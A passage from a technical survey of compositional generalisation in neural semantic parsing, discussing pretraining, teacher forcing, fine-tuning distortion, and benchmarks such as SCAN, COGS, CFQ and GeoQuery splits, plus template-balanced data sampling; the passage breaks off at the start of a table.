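Pretraining can also make a model more likely to learn the right rule. Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, trained models to turn statements into questions using examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. They tested the models on statements like "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten", where only the main-verb rule gives a grammatical question. The pretrained models BART and T5 moved the right word in 96% and 87% of the English test sentences. Two networks without pretraining did so in 11% and 7%, although both got 95% of the familiar kinds of sentence right.

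So the same kind of model that put Utah among the cities can resolve an ambiguity correctly, but it did so under more favourable conditions. Mueller and colleagues used 100,000 training examples, about half of which only required copying the sentence. Ordinary text is also full of examples of English grammar, but not of the choice between two database tables.

### How one wrong token spreads

The reference query for Utah's population names the table `state` three times, once in each clause. Under teacher forcing, the decoder receives the correct first `state` before it predicts the next one, so it can reduce its loss on the later two by copying the first, without using the question. Only the first table name requires the decoder to link the question to the table. When the parser writes a query on its own and wrongly starts with `city`, the same copying repeats the error in the other two clauses.

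In SeqZero without the untuned model, accuracy on WHERE clauses fell from 92.3% to 71.4% when the parser had to build on its own earlier clauses instead of the correct ones.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict an early token, as well as spread an early error. They gave models a list of connections between numbered points. Several paths led away from a starting point, and the model had to write out the one that ended at a given goal. Choosing the first step requires working out which path reaches the goal. Once that step is known, each later step only requires looking up the next connection.

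The models fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new examples their first step was random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training on the same paths written backwards, so that no step required planning, greatly improved the results, which showed that the order of the tokens had caused the failure rather than a lack of data or capacity.

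This result applies only partly to SQL. A parser can learn to copy a table name the way the path-finding models learned to follow a path, but it doesn't have to trace a long chain of connections to choose the first table. The path-finding models also failed on new examples of the same kind they had trained on, whereas fine-tuned parsers do much better on familiar templates than on new ones. For parsers, teacher forcing explains how the error spreads better than it explains why the first table is wrong.

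### Does fine-tuning damage what pretraining taught?

BART may have information about Utah from pretraining that fine-tuning then makes less useful. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied how this can happen. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a network's last layer, or head, and leaves the features from earlier layers unchanged.

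A small example, similar to one in the paper, shows the mechanism. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained network already computes this sum as a feature, and the head multiplies it by a number $v$. In every training example, $x_2$ is zero.

- Linear probing finds $v = 1$, which is correct for all inputs.
- Fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and changes the feature and the head together, in small steps. The coefficient of $x_1$ grows along with $v$ until their product is 1. The coefficient of $x_2$ never changes, because $x_2$ is always zero. Training ends with the feature $1.27x_1 + x_2$ and $v = 0.79$, so the network computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$.

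Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but the fine-tuned network is wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't zero.

Kumar and colleagues studied two-layer linear networks whose head starts at zero or at random values. They proved that if the pretrained features are nearly perfect and the test data vary in directions that the training data don't cover, fine-tuning produces a much larger test error than linear probing. This holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem.

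They also ran experiments on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on the familiar images and 59.3% on the unfamiliar, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network gave the best averages, 85.7% and 68.9%, as expected if a poor starting head causes the distortion.

Wortsman and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in CLIP. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average on five unfamiliar variants from 73.4% to 68.6%. They built CLIP's starting head from the names of the image categories, rather than starting it at zero or at random. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data even without a bad starting head.

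Both sets of experiments used image classification, and Kumar and colleagues' smallest training sets had about 20,000 images. Their proof doesn't directly cover BART either, because a BART-based parser keeps the pretrained output layer and doesn't need a new head.

The closest evidence from semantic parsing is that BART-base selected the right FROM clause less often after fine-tuning than before. This result has at least two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have damaged BART's internal representation of Utah as a state, or it may have left that representation intact and trained the decoder to rely on the wording. To distinguish between these, one could train a simple classifier to predict the type of place from BART's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning.

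### How far pattern matching can reach

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, worked out what a learner can get right if it relies only on patterns in its training examples. They consider tasks in which each input is a sequence of fixed length and each output is a single token. Two fragments of an input are functionally $k$-equivalent if they meet two conditions:

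- The training set contains at least $k$ distinct pairs of inputs that are identical except that one has the first fragment where the other has the second.
- In every such pair, both inputs have the same output.

The $k$-coverage of a training set consists of its own inputs and every input reachable from them by one or more swaps of equivalent fragments. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation within this coverage.

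The definition applies to the choice of table if we treat a question as a wording plus a place. Suppose the training set pairs both "how many people live in" and "where is" with Chicago, Boston and Dallas, and the table is always cities. The two wordings then agree in three shared contexts, so they are 3-equivalent. If the set also contains "where is utah", with the table of states, a pattern matcher can swap the wording to get "how many people live in utah" and the correct table. Without "where is utah" or a similar link, a pattern matcher cannot reach the right answer from these examples.

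More questions about people living in cities add evidence only if "where is" also occurs with the same cities. Repeating a question exactly adds no evidence, because the definition counts only distinct pairs.

For an unseen template, the prediction depends on whether we treat the whole template or each token as the output. Swapping fragments can match a known output to a new input but can't create a new output, so it can never produce an unseen template if the whole template is the output. But a decoder writes one token at a time, and every token in a new template may be familiar. Each token then needs its own support in the training data. For instance, the examples above could support choosing the table of states, but they don't support writing `population` after `state.`.

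To test the account, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on randomly generated tasks. In the simplest task, the output was $f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$, where both functions were random tables over 50 tokens. Because the tables were random, the only regularity a model could exploit was the way the two functions combined.

With 10,000 training examples, the models learned test inputs covered at high values of $k$ sooner and more reliably than weakly supported ones. On test inputs outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance level, about one in 50, no matter how long training lasted. A single shared context was often not enough. With 5,000 examples, every test input that combined familiar steps was already covered at $k = 1$, but the models went from failure to full success only at around 20,000 examples.

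Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a learner of this kind needs. If the task has $n$ different tokens, the number of examples required to get all new combinations of familiar steps right grows roughly as

$$n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}.$$

The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires nearly five times as many examples. It stayed the same for GPT-2 models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

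It's uncertain how well these results apply to a fine-tuned parser. Chang and colleagues note that natural language has regularities their random tasks lack. A model might learn that the order of two arguments never matters, or reuse one operation in several places, and so generalize beyond the coverage of its examples. BART was also pretrained on ordinary text, from which it may have learned to link Utah with other states before fine-tuning. A full account of its coverage would include that text as well as the few hundred training pairs.

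BART-large's 72.5% on new GeoQuery templates isn't enough to tell whether it went beyond pattern matching. That would require working out which tokens of the correct queries the training set already covered.

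## How do benchmarks test for new combinations?

Researchers keep some kind of combination out of the training examples and then test the parser on it. They have to know what the training set contained to tell whether the parser has combined familiar parts or repeated something it has seen. Benchmarks differ mainly in what they keep out, which can be any of the following: a whole query template, a known word in a new position, a longer or deeper structure, or a pair of neighbouring symbols in the program.

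### How much can a parser score by recalling templates?

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' template split holds whole query templates out of training. An ordinary split assigns each question separately, so a parser may train on a question about Ohio's population and then be tested on the same question about Utah's.

The score of the slot-filling parser described earlier on an ordinary split measures how much recall alone can achieve. The parser always scores zero on a template split because every test question needs a template it doesn't have.

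The table compares it with a sequence-to-sequence parser that can also copy words from the question. The "perfect recall" column shows what a slot-filling parser would score if it always chose the right template when one was available and filled every slot correctly. All scores are percentages.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Slot-filling, ordinary split | Perfect recall, ordinary split | Sequence-to-sequence, ordinary split | Sequence-to-sequence, template split |
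|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 69 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52 | 84 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 57 | 78 | 71 | 20 |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0 | 11 | 81 | 74 |

On the ordinary split of Advising, the slot-filling parser, which can only reuse templates, beat the sequence-to-sequence parser by ten points. The sequence-to-sequence parser scored 70% on that split but got almost nothing right on new templates, so the 70% is no evidence that it could build a query rather than reuse a template.

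The perfect-recall scores also show that ordinary splits contain some new templates. On GeoQuery, 22% of the ordinary test questions need a template that the training set lacks. On Academic, the figure is 89% because nearly every question has its own query. The two kinds of split are therefore almost the same test on Academic, and the sequence-to-sequence parser lost only seven points between them. A small gap between the two scores can therefore mean that the dataset repeats few templates.

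In a template split, some test queries may need symbols that never appear in the training set. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) made a template split of Spider, a collection of questions about many databases. In that split, 30.3% of the test examples contained a symbol absent from training. T5-Base got 53.9% of these examples right and 61.6% of the rest. Some errors on a template split may therefore come from a missing symbol rather than a failure to combine known ones.

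### SCAN: a verb the network has seen only on its own

GeoQuery's questions come from people, so a parser can also fail on a new template because the wording is unfamiliar. Lake and Baroni removed this difficulty in SCAN by generating both the commands and the correct outputs from a small set of rules. SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct output. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes:

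`LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK`

In SCAN's best-known test, the training set contains "jump" by itself and every command that doesn't use "jump", such as "walk twice" and "run left". The test set contains all the other commands with "jump". Lake and Baroni presented "jump" by itself in about 10% of training steps so that the networks would learn the word. Even so, no network got more than 1.2% of the test commands right.

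When they held out "turn left" in the same way, the best network scored 90.3%. This is probably because the networks saw the action `LTURN` in many other training outputs, such as `LTURN WALK` for "walk left", whereas they saw `JUMP` only as the output of "jump".

Lake and Baroni then added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn to use "jump" in new combinations, but only after seeing it in several others.

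SCAN's length test trains networks on the 16,990 commands that require up to 22 actions and tests them on the 3,920 that require 24 to 48. The best network reached 20.8% accuracy. Some of its errors came from stopping too early, so Lake and Baroni also forced it to produce outputs of the correct length. This raised its accuracy to 60.2%, and the remaining errors were sequences with the right number of actions but some wrong actions.

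In a later comparison by Shaw and colleagues, the pretrained T5-Base scored 99.5% on the "jump" test, 62.0% on "turn left" and 14.4% on the length test. For T5, "turn left" is therefore harder than "jump", the reverse of the earlier results, and only the length test is about as hard as before. Several systems designed with SCAN in mind reached 100% on all three.

### COGS: new positions and deeper nesting

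SCAN's commands cover very little of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger grammar to generate ordinary-looking sentences, together with logical formulas for their meaning. The sentence "A cat smiled" has the formula:

`cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)`

It means that there is a cat, $x_1$, and a smiling event, $x_2$, and that the cat does the smiling. The subscripts are the positions of "cat" and "smiled" in the sentence, counting from zero.

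The training set has 24,155 examples, and an ordinary test set has 3,000 more from the same distribution. The main test has 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 examples of each. Kim and Linzen divide these kinds into two groups.

In the 18 lexical cases, a known word appears in a known structure, but the two have not occurred together in training. For instance, "hedgehog" appears in one training sentence as the subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test sentences use it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Other lexical cases use a verb in the passive when it appeared only in the active during training, or put a noun in a sentence when it appeared only as a single word.

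In the three structural cases, the structure itself is new. In one, the training set includes phrases such as "the cake on the plate" only as objects, while the test set uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned." The other two cases nest phrases or clauses more deeply than in training. Training sentences have up to two levels of nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and test sentences have three to twelve.

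Kim and Linzen trained three kinds of network from scratch, five times each. Average accuracy was between 96% and 99% on the ordinary test. On the new combinations, it was 35% for a Transformer, the type of network BART and T5 use, and 32% and 16% for two LSTMs. These scores varied a good deal between runs that differed only in the random seed, with standard deviations of six to eight percentage points.

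Nearly all the correct answers were in the lexical cases, and accuracy on the structural cases was at or near zero. In the two nesting cases, 90.3% of the errors were outputs that ended too early. Showing each held-out word in 100 training examples instead of one clearly improved the lexical scores, but this change doesn't apply to the structural cases.

According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022), the lexical cases amount to learning how to fill fixed templates. On this view, most of COGS tests a more flexible form of the slot filling done by Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' parser. A model that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 18 out of 21, or 86%, so a high overall score can hide failure on new structures unless the two groups are reported separately.

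### CFQ: choosing the split by measurement

In SCAN and COGS, researchers chose the held-out combinations by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, instead defined a measure of how new the combinations in a test set are, then searched for the train-test split that maximized this measure.

They applied it to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. A program generated the questions along with queries in SPARQL, a query language for databases of linked facts such as Freebase. One of the simplest examples is "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name. Its query is:

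`select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`

The measure distinguishes atoms, the building blocks of an example, from compounds, which are combinations of atoms. Keysers and colleagues illustrate this with two training questions, "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" A good test question would be "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", because the training questions contain all of its parts but not this arrangement. In CFQ, the atoms are the rules that generated the examples, and the compounds are groups of rules that fed into one another.

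A good split should have similar atoms in training and test, so that the parser knows all the parts, but dissimilar compounds. To measure similarity, let $p_k$ be compound $k$'s share of all the compounds in the training set, and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient of the two distributions is

$$C_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

where the exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The divergence is $1 - C_\alpha$.

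Each term of the sum is a weighted geometric mean of $p_k$ and $q_k$, so it is at most the weighted average $\alpha p_k + (1-\alpha) q_k$, and equals it only if $p_k = q_k$. These averages add up to 1, so the coefficient is at most 1, and equals 1 only if the two distributions are identical. If the distributions have no compound in common, every term has a zero factor, so the coefficient is 0. The divergence therefore ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

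Suppose there are three compounds, A, B and C. Half of the training compounds are A and half are B, while half of the test compounds are B and half are C. With $\alpha = 0.1$:

| Compound | Training share | Test share | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | $0.5^{0.1} \times 0^{0.9} = 0$ |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5^{0.1} \times 0.5^{0.9} = 0.5$ |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | $0^{0.1} \times 0.5^{0.9} = 0$ |

The coefficient is 0.5, so the divergence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

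In this example, any other exponent between 0 and 1 would give the same result, because the one shared compound is equally common in training and test. The exponent matters when a compound's share differs between the two. Keysers and colleagues use 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. To see why, suppose two compounds each make up half of the test set, and the second is either very rare in training or absent.

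| Training shares | Divergence with exponent 0.5 | Divergence with exponent 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

With an exponent of 0.5, a compound that is rare in training already produces most of the divergence, and removing it adds little. This exponent suits atoms, whose frequencies in training and test should match as closely as possible. With 0.1, the divergence more than triples when the rare compound is removed from training. This suits compounds, because whether the parser has seen a combination at all matters more than how often. As the exponent approaches zero, the divergence approaches the share of test compounds that never occur in training.

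Large compounds contain smaller ones, so Keysers and colleagues could end up counting nearly the same thing several times. To avoid this, they give less weight to a compound that almost always occurs inside the same larger one.

Their search for a split works as follows:

1. It starts with an empty training set and an empty test set.
2. It adds one example at a time to one of the two sets, choosing the example that keeps the atom and compound divergences closest to their targets.
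3. It sometimes removes an example, so as not to get stuck with a poor early choice.

Some of the search's choices are random, so repeated searches produce different splits. Keysers and colleagues published three of these splits for CFQ, called maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits. Each has about 96,000 training examples and 12,000 test examples. The table compares them with other ways of splitting the same data.

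| Split of CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| By query template | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| By length of the query | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| The three MCD splits | 0.020 | 0.694 to 0.713 |

The template split has almost the same compounds in training and test, even though no test template occurs in training. CFQ has nearly 35,000 templates when property names are also masked, so most test templates probably differ only slightly from one in the training set.

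Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch. All three got 97% to 99% of the questions right on a random split, but averaged 15% to 19% on the MCD splits. The most common error was to leave out part of the query. For "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best network left out the condition for "female".

They chose the training settings on a random split and recommend that others do the same, because tuning on questions with the same new combinations as the test set leaks information about the test, as happened with SeqZero.

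Kim and Linzen object that a split chosen by divergence may not correspond to any principled difference in language. Most of the held-out combinations in COGS have a simple description, such as "this noun never occurs as an object", and never occur in training. An MCD split only makes many combinations much rarer or more common in training than in the test set. A low score on an MCD split is therefore harder to interpret, but the split covers far more kinds of combination than anyone could list by hand.

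### GeoQuery: divergence for questions that people wrote

Keysers and colleagues' method requires a record of the rules that generated each example, which doesn't exist for questions written by people. Shaw and colleagues therefore adapted the method to use only the program, which is the target of the translation, and named their version target maximum compound divergence (TMCD).

They worked with GeoQuery in FunQL, which nests functions. Each FunQL symbol, such as `longest` or `river`, is an atom, and each combination of a symbol with the symbols directly inside it, such as `longest(river)`, is a compound. They kept the exponent of 0.1 for compounds but simplified the condition on atoms to require only that each one appear in the training set.

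The search starts from a random split and swaps examples between the training and test sets until the training set contains every atom. It then makes any swap that raises the compound divergence while keeping every atom in the training set, and stops when it can't find another.

One of the test questions is "how many states are next to major rivers", with the program:

`answer(count(intersection(state, next_to_2(intersection(major, river)))))`

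In the training programs, `intersection` comes directly after `major` 28 times, but `river` never does. T5-Base wrote another `intersection` directly after `major` and got the query wrong.

Shaw and colleagues also made a new template split of GeoQuery and a length split, which puts the longer examples in the test set. The table shows T5-Base's exact-match accuracy on each.

| Split of GeoQuery in FunQL | Compound divergence | Test examples with an unseen symbol | T5-Base |
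|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 1.4% | 91.1% |
| Template | 0.07 | 0.9% | 87.0% |
| Length | 0.17 | 4.3% | 39.1% |
| TMCD | 0.19 | 0% | 54.3% |

T5-Base scored only four points lower when just the templates were new, but 37 points lower on the TMCD split, even though that split's training set contained every symbol in the test programs. The length split was even harder. T5-Base's outputs on it were not much longer than the longest training program, much as models ended their outputs too early on SCAN and COGS.

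A template split can be harder than a TMCD split. On Spider, T5-Base scored 59.3% on the template split and 60.9% on the TMCD split. In the template split, 30.3% of test examples contained symbols that did not appear in training, which the TMCD split rules out.

The divergences of CFQ and GeoQuery can't be compared directly because they are calculated over different kinds of compounds. CFQ's compounds are groups of generation rules, and the groups vary in size, while each GeoQuery compound is a symbol and its immediate neighbours in the program. A GeoQuery split with a divergence of 0.19 therefore doesn't necessarily contain more familiar combinations than a CFQ split with a divergence of 0.70.

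### SMCalFlow-CS: combining two skills

A voice assistant developer may have separate collections of requests about calendars and about colleagues, but few requests that involve both. *Compositional Generalization for Neural Semantic Parsing via Span-level Supervised Attention* (Yin, Fang and colleagues, 2021) introduced SMCalFlow-CS, a benchmark built around this situation. It uses requests that people wrote for SMCalFlow, a large set of dialogues with an assistant.

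The training set has 24,763 requests to create events, such as "Schedule dinner with Adam tomorrow", and 641 about who works with whom, such as "Who's on Abby's team now?" Half of the test set consists of requests that combine the two. One such request is "Add meeting with Adam and his team", which has the simplified program:

`CreateEvent(attendees=List(Adam, FindTeam(recipient=Adam)))`

Yin and colleagues thought that producing correct programs with no combined examples would be too hard, because the single-skill requests don't include phrases like "Adam and his team" or the use of `List` to join several people. They therefore added 16, 32, 64 or 128 combined requests to the training set. They kept redrawing these requests until they covered a prepared list of phrases, such as "with my manager", so the sample isn't purely random.

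Their basic parser used a pretrained BERT encoder and a decoder without pretraining. On combined requests, it scored 33.6% with 16 combined training examples, 53.5% with 32, 64.2% with 64 and 71.3% with 128. Its accuracy on single-skill requests stayed at about 83% throughout.

This is "few-shot" in a narrower sense than in the GeoQuery experiments. The parser has more than 25,000 examples of the separate skills and lacks only examples of their combination.

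Later work usually uses 8, 16 and 32 combined examples. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) uses these numbers and regenerates the data in a more compact program notation. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) uses the same numbers.

The table lists the main tests with the number of distinct examples in each.

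| Test | Source of questions | Training examples | Test examples | What the training set lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, template split (SQL) | People | 536 | 182 | All templates in the test set |
| SCAN, "jump" | Rules | 13,204 | 7,706 | "Jump" in any longer command |
| SCAN, length | Rules | 16,990 | 3,920 | Outputs of more than 22 actions |
| COGS | Rules | 24,155 | 21,000 | 18 lexical and 3 structural kinds of combination |
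| CFQ, each MCD split | Rules | About 96,000 | About 12,000 | Many of the compounds common in the test set |
| GeoQuery, length (FunQL) | People | 440 | 440 | The longer examples |
| GeoQuery, TMCD (FunQL) | People | 440 | 440 | Many pairs of neighbouring symbols in the test programs |
| SMCalFlow-CS | People | 25,404, plus the combined requests | 1,325 | All but a few requests that combine two skills |

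### Why the same benchmark can give different scores

Yang and colleagues tested BART-base with SQL on a template split of GeoQuery, where it scored 44.5%. Shaw and colleagues tested T5-Base with FunQL on another template split of GeoQuery, where it scored 87.0%. The scores can't be directly compared as measures of how well the models handle new templates, because the tests used different query languages.

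The output language changes which decisions the parser has to make. FunQL has no FROM clause, so BART-base's most common error has no exact counterpart in it. Shaw and colleagues also replaced every name with a placeholder such as `m0`, in both the question and the program. In their format, "what river flows through m0" becomes `answer(intersection(river, traverse_2(m0)))`, which doesn't include what kind of place `m0` is. By the same pattern, the program for Utah's population would be something like `answer(population_1(m0))`.

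The output language also changes which questions share a template. Shaw and colleagues couldn't reuse the existing template split because some templates that differ in SQL become identical in FunQL, so reusing it would have put the same template in both the training and test sets. Questions with the same SQL query can also have different logical forms in other notations, as in Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' example of "what state has the largest capital" and "which state 's capital city is the largest".

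When they retrained an existing parser on logical forms for GeoQuery and ATIS, it did about as well on a template split as on an ordinary split. They suggest that logical forms follow the wording of the question more closely than SQL does, which makes it easier for a parser to learn how the parts fit together. A large drop on new SQL templates may therefore be partly due to SQL.

Other benchmarks are just as sensitive to notation. Qiu and colleagues compared the original programs in COGS and CFQ with simpler equivalents, and models were less accurate with the original notation in every case. *ReCOGS* (2023) finds that three incidental details of how COGS formulas are written have large effects on scores.

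Even small changes to how programs are written can affect scores. Yin and colleagues tested their parsers on two versions of SMCalFlow-CS that differed mainly in argument order and some cosmetic simplifications of the programs. With 16 combined examples, one of their parsers scored 46.8% on one version and 54.9% on the other. A 16-example score in Qiu and colleagues' notation therefore can't be fairly compared with either figure.

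Template splits also differ in whether they hide the names of tables and columns. On CFQ, results can differ even when the data, notation and splitting method are the same. The three MCD splits have nearly equal divergences, but in Yin and colleagues' experiments, T5-Base scored 62.4% on the first, 33.0% on the second and 23.0% on the third. The average was 39.5%, so a paper that reported only the first split would make the same parser look far better than one that reported the average.

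## Are more examples enough, or must their structures differ?

When Yang and colleagues varied the size of the training set, BART improved on new templates as long as each added example had its own template, and stopped improving once most added examples repeated old templates. The experiment changed the number of examples and the number of templates together. To separate their effects, researchers have removed examples of common templates, changed how often a model is trained on the same examples, and chosen small training sets from very large pools.

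### Fewer examples of the common templates

The simplest change is to remove examples. Oren and colleagues did this by capping each template at 20 training examples in DROP, a dataset of questions about text passages. DROP was the only one of their paper's five datasets they capped, because its templates were so unevenly distributed. The reduced training set had 582 examples of 73 templates, or about eight per template.

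The DROP programs contain operations but no names, tables or columns. A question that asks how much longer one touchdown was than another becomes a subtraction of two selected numbers, no matter which players are involved. A parser can therefore do well on an ordinary test by choosing among a few familiar programs.

The table gives exact-match scores with and without the cap, averaged over five seeds. The grammar-based parsers can output only valid programs, and ELMo is a pretrained language model used to represent the question's words.

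| Parser | Random split, no cap | Random split, capped | New templates, no cap | New templates, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 49.8 | 45.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Grammar-based | 51.6 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Grammar-based with ELMo | 52.8 | 57.8 | 0.8 | 13.2 |

All three parsers improved on new templates, but the first two got only about six and ten more questions right out of 385, and both got worse on the random split. Only the parser with ELMo gained much. The cap didn't change which templates were in the training set, so that parser's gain must come from the more even mix rather than from seeing more templates.

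### The same examples, repeated more often

Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, tested repetition without removing anything. They trained small Transformers from scratch on GeoQuery, with logical forms as output, and compared three schedules with the same total number of training steps:

- In the normal schedule, every pass covered the whole training set.
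- In the second, the model spent the first 20% of the steps on only a fifth of the examples. The rest then came in gradually, and the full set was in use by 80% of the steps.
- The third worked in the same way, but the first examples contained only a fifth of the dataset's "primitives", its basic vocabulary items.

| Schedule | New templates | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42.4% | 64.5% |
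| A fifth of the examples first | 24.8% | 55.5% |
| A fifth of the primitives first | 1.7% | 43.1% |

Starting with a fifth of the examples lowered the score by 18 points on new templates and by 9 on the random split. Repetition therefore did more harm when the parser had to build a new query. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of repetition, because the examples added later also got fewer training passes.

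When Zhou and colleagues enlarged the training set 20-fold, the second schedule lowered scores on new templates by only three points, perhaps because a fifth of the larger set was still a lot of data. They mention similar results for fine-tuned T5 models, which overfit substantially when trained repeatedly on similar examples, but they call these findings preliminary.

They also enlarged the training set without adding any structures, by making 200 copies of the whole vocabulary (so that "walk" had copies such as "walk2") and rewriting the examples with the copied words. On a SCAN test that holds out the phrase "around right", accuracy rose from 19.9% to 95.5%. On new GeoQuery templates it rose from 42.4% to 43.6%, which is within the variation between runs. New words were almost enough for the SCAN test, where the held-out phrase behaves like others in training, but they did little for new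 query structures.

### Picking 5,000 examples out of 5.8 million

A developer who can generate examples automatically has a nearly unlimited supply, but most of the examples repeat the same structures. In *Finding needles in a haystack*, Oren, Herzig and Berant (2021) had 1,619 annotated questions about restaurants, hotels, books and similar topics, which used only 33 templates. A hand-built grammar that generates questions and programs together also gave them 5.8 million synthetic training pairs with 251 templates.

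Their templates are coarse because they mask tables, properties and operators as well as names, so a request for hotels that allow pets has the same template as one for books in ebook format. The main test set has 304 natural questions, which use 20 templates that appear in neither the annotated nor the synthetic training data. BART-base, fine-tuned on the annotated questions alone, scored 81.2% on a random split and 20.1% on these new templates.

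Oren and colleagues then trained BART on a sample of the synthetic pairs before fine-tuning it on the annotated ones. A random sample mostly contains the commonest templates. Their alternative chooses a template first and then a random example of it. If template $T$ makes up a share $p(T)$ of the pool, the probability of choosing it is

$$\frac{p(T)^\alpha}{\sum_{T'} p(T')^\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary random sampling, and $\alpha = 0$ makes every template equally likely. For two templates with shares of 90% and 10%, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives sampling probabilities of 75% and 25%. Accuracy on new templates rose gradually as $\alpha$ decreased.

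The next table compares random samples with samples balanced across templates. Each accuracy is an average over 15 models, and the template counts include templates in the annotated data.

| Synthetic examples | Templates, random | Accuracy, random | Templates, balanced | Accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 70 | 14.8% | 256 | 27.8% |
| 5,000 | 77 | 22.2% | 258 | 41.4% |
| 10,000 | 95 | 27.6% | 261 | 39.0% |
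| 60,000 | 152 | 28.6% | 261 | 43.1% |
| 120,000 | 169 | 31.8% | 261 | 43.0% |
| 500,000 | 193 | 35.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 1,000,000 | 223 | 37.7% | not tested | not tested |

At 5,000 examples, balancing the templates nearly doubled accuracy. The safer conclusion is that these 5,000 examples did as well as a million random ones. Oren and colleagues emphasise that they did better, but the margin is 3.7 points, not much more than the standard deviation between models (about 3 points), and the two models scored about the same on the development questions, at 36.1% and 36.5%. They also succeeded on almost the same templates, about 40% of those in the development set.

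Balancing did not hurt accuracy on familiar templates. With 5,000 synthetic examples, the random-split score was 83.4% for the balanced sample and 78.9% for the random one. After training on only 2,000 randomly sampled synthetic examples, BART scored lower on both tests than it did with no synthetic data.

The number of examples still mattered. Going from 2,000 to 5,000 balanced examples added only two templates, but accuracy rose by almost 14 points. The average number of examples per template went from about 8 to 19, so each template appeared with more tables and properties. Adding examples beyond 5,000 brought no clear improvement.

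Oren and colleagues also classified the errors in a small sample of predictions. After training on 5,000 random examples, 30% of the errors were structural, such as misplaced parentheses. After training on 5,000 balanced examples, none were structural, and nearly all were mismatches with the question, such as a missing filter.

### Choosing examples by the pieces of their programs

Template balancing treats two programs as entirely different even if they differ in only one operation. Oren and colleagues also tried sampling evenly over smaller pieces of programs. This beat random sampling at every sample size but never did better than template balancing.

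Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2022), in *Structurally Diverse Sampling for Sample-Efficient Training and Comprehensive Evaluation*, had more success with small pieces. They represent each program as a tree. For "number of black dogs", the program is:

`Count(Filter(Black, Find(Dog)))`

`Count` is at the top with `Filter` below it, `Filter` has `Black` and `Find` below it, and `Dog` is below `Find`. A subtree is a connected part of this tree, such as `Filter` with `Black`, or `Filter` with `Find` and `Dog`. Gupta and colleagues use all subtrees of up to four symbols. Their sampler starts with a pool of labelled examples and an empty training set, and works as follows:

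1. Among the subtrees it has not yet chosen, it takes the one that occurs in the most examples in the pool.
2. It moves one example that contains this subtree from the pool to the training set.
3. It marks the subtree as chosen and returns to the first step, until the training set is full. If it has chosen every subtree, it clears the marks and starts again.

The basic version picks a random example in the second step. Two other versions pick an example whose template is not yet in the training set, either at random or by taking the most common such template. These two versions vary both the small pieces and the overall structure of the examples.

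The sampler marks only the subtree each example was chosen for, not the others the example contains. Since every dataset in the study has at least 3,000 subtrees, a training set of 300 examples is chosen for roughly the 300 most common, one example each. A subtree found in half the pool therefore has one example chosen for it, as does a subtree found in one program out of fifty. In a random sample, the more common subtree would appear 25 times as often.

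Gupta and colleagues tested this on five datasets:

| Dataset | Subject | Questions | Examples | Templates | Subtrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
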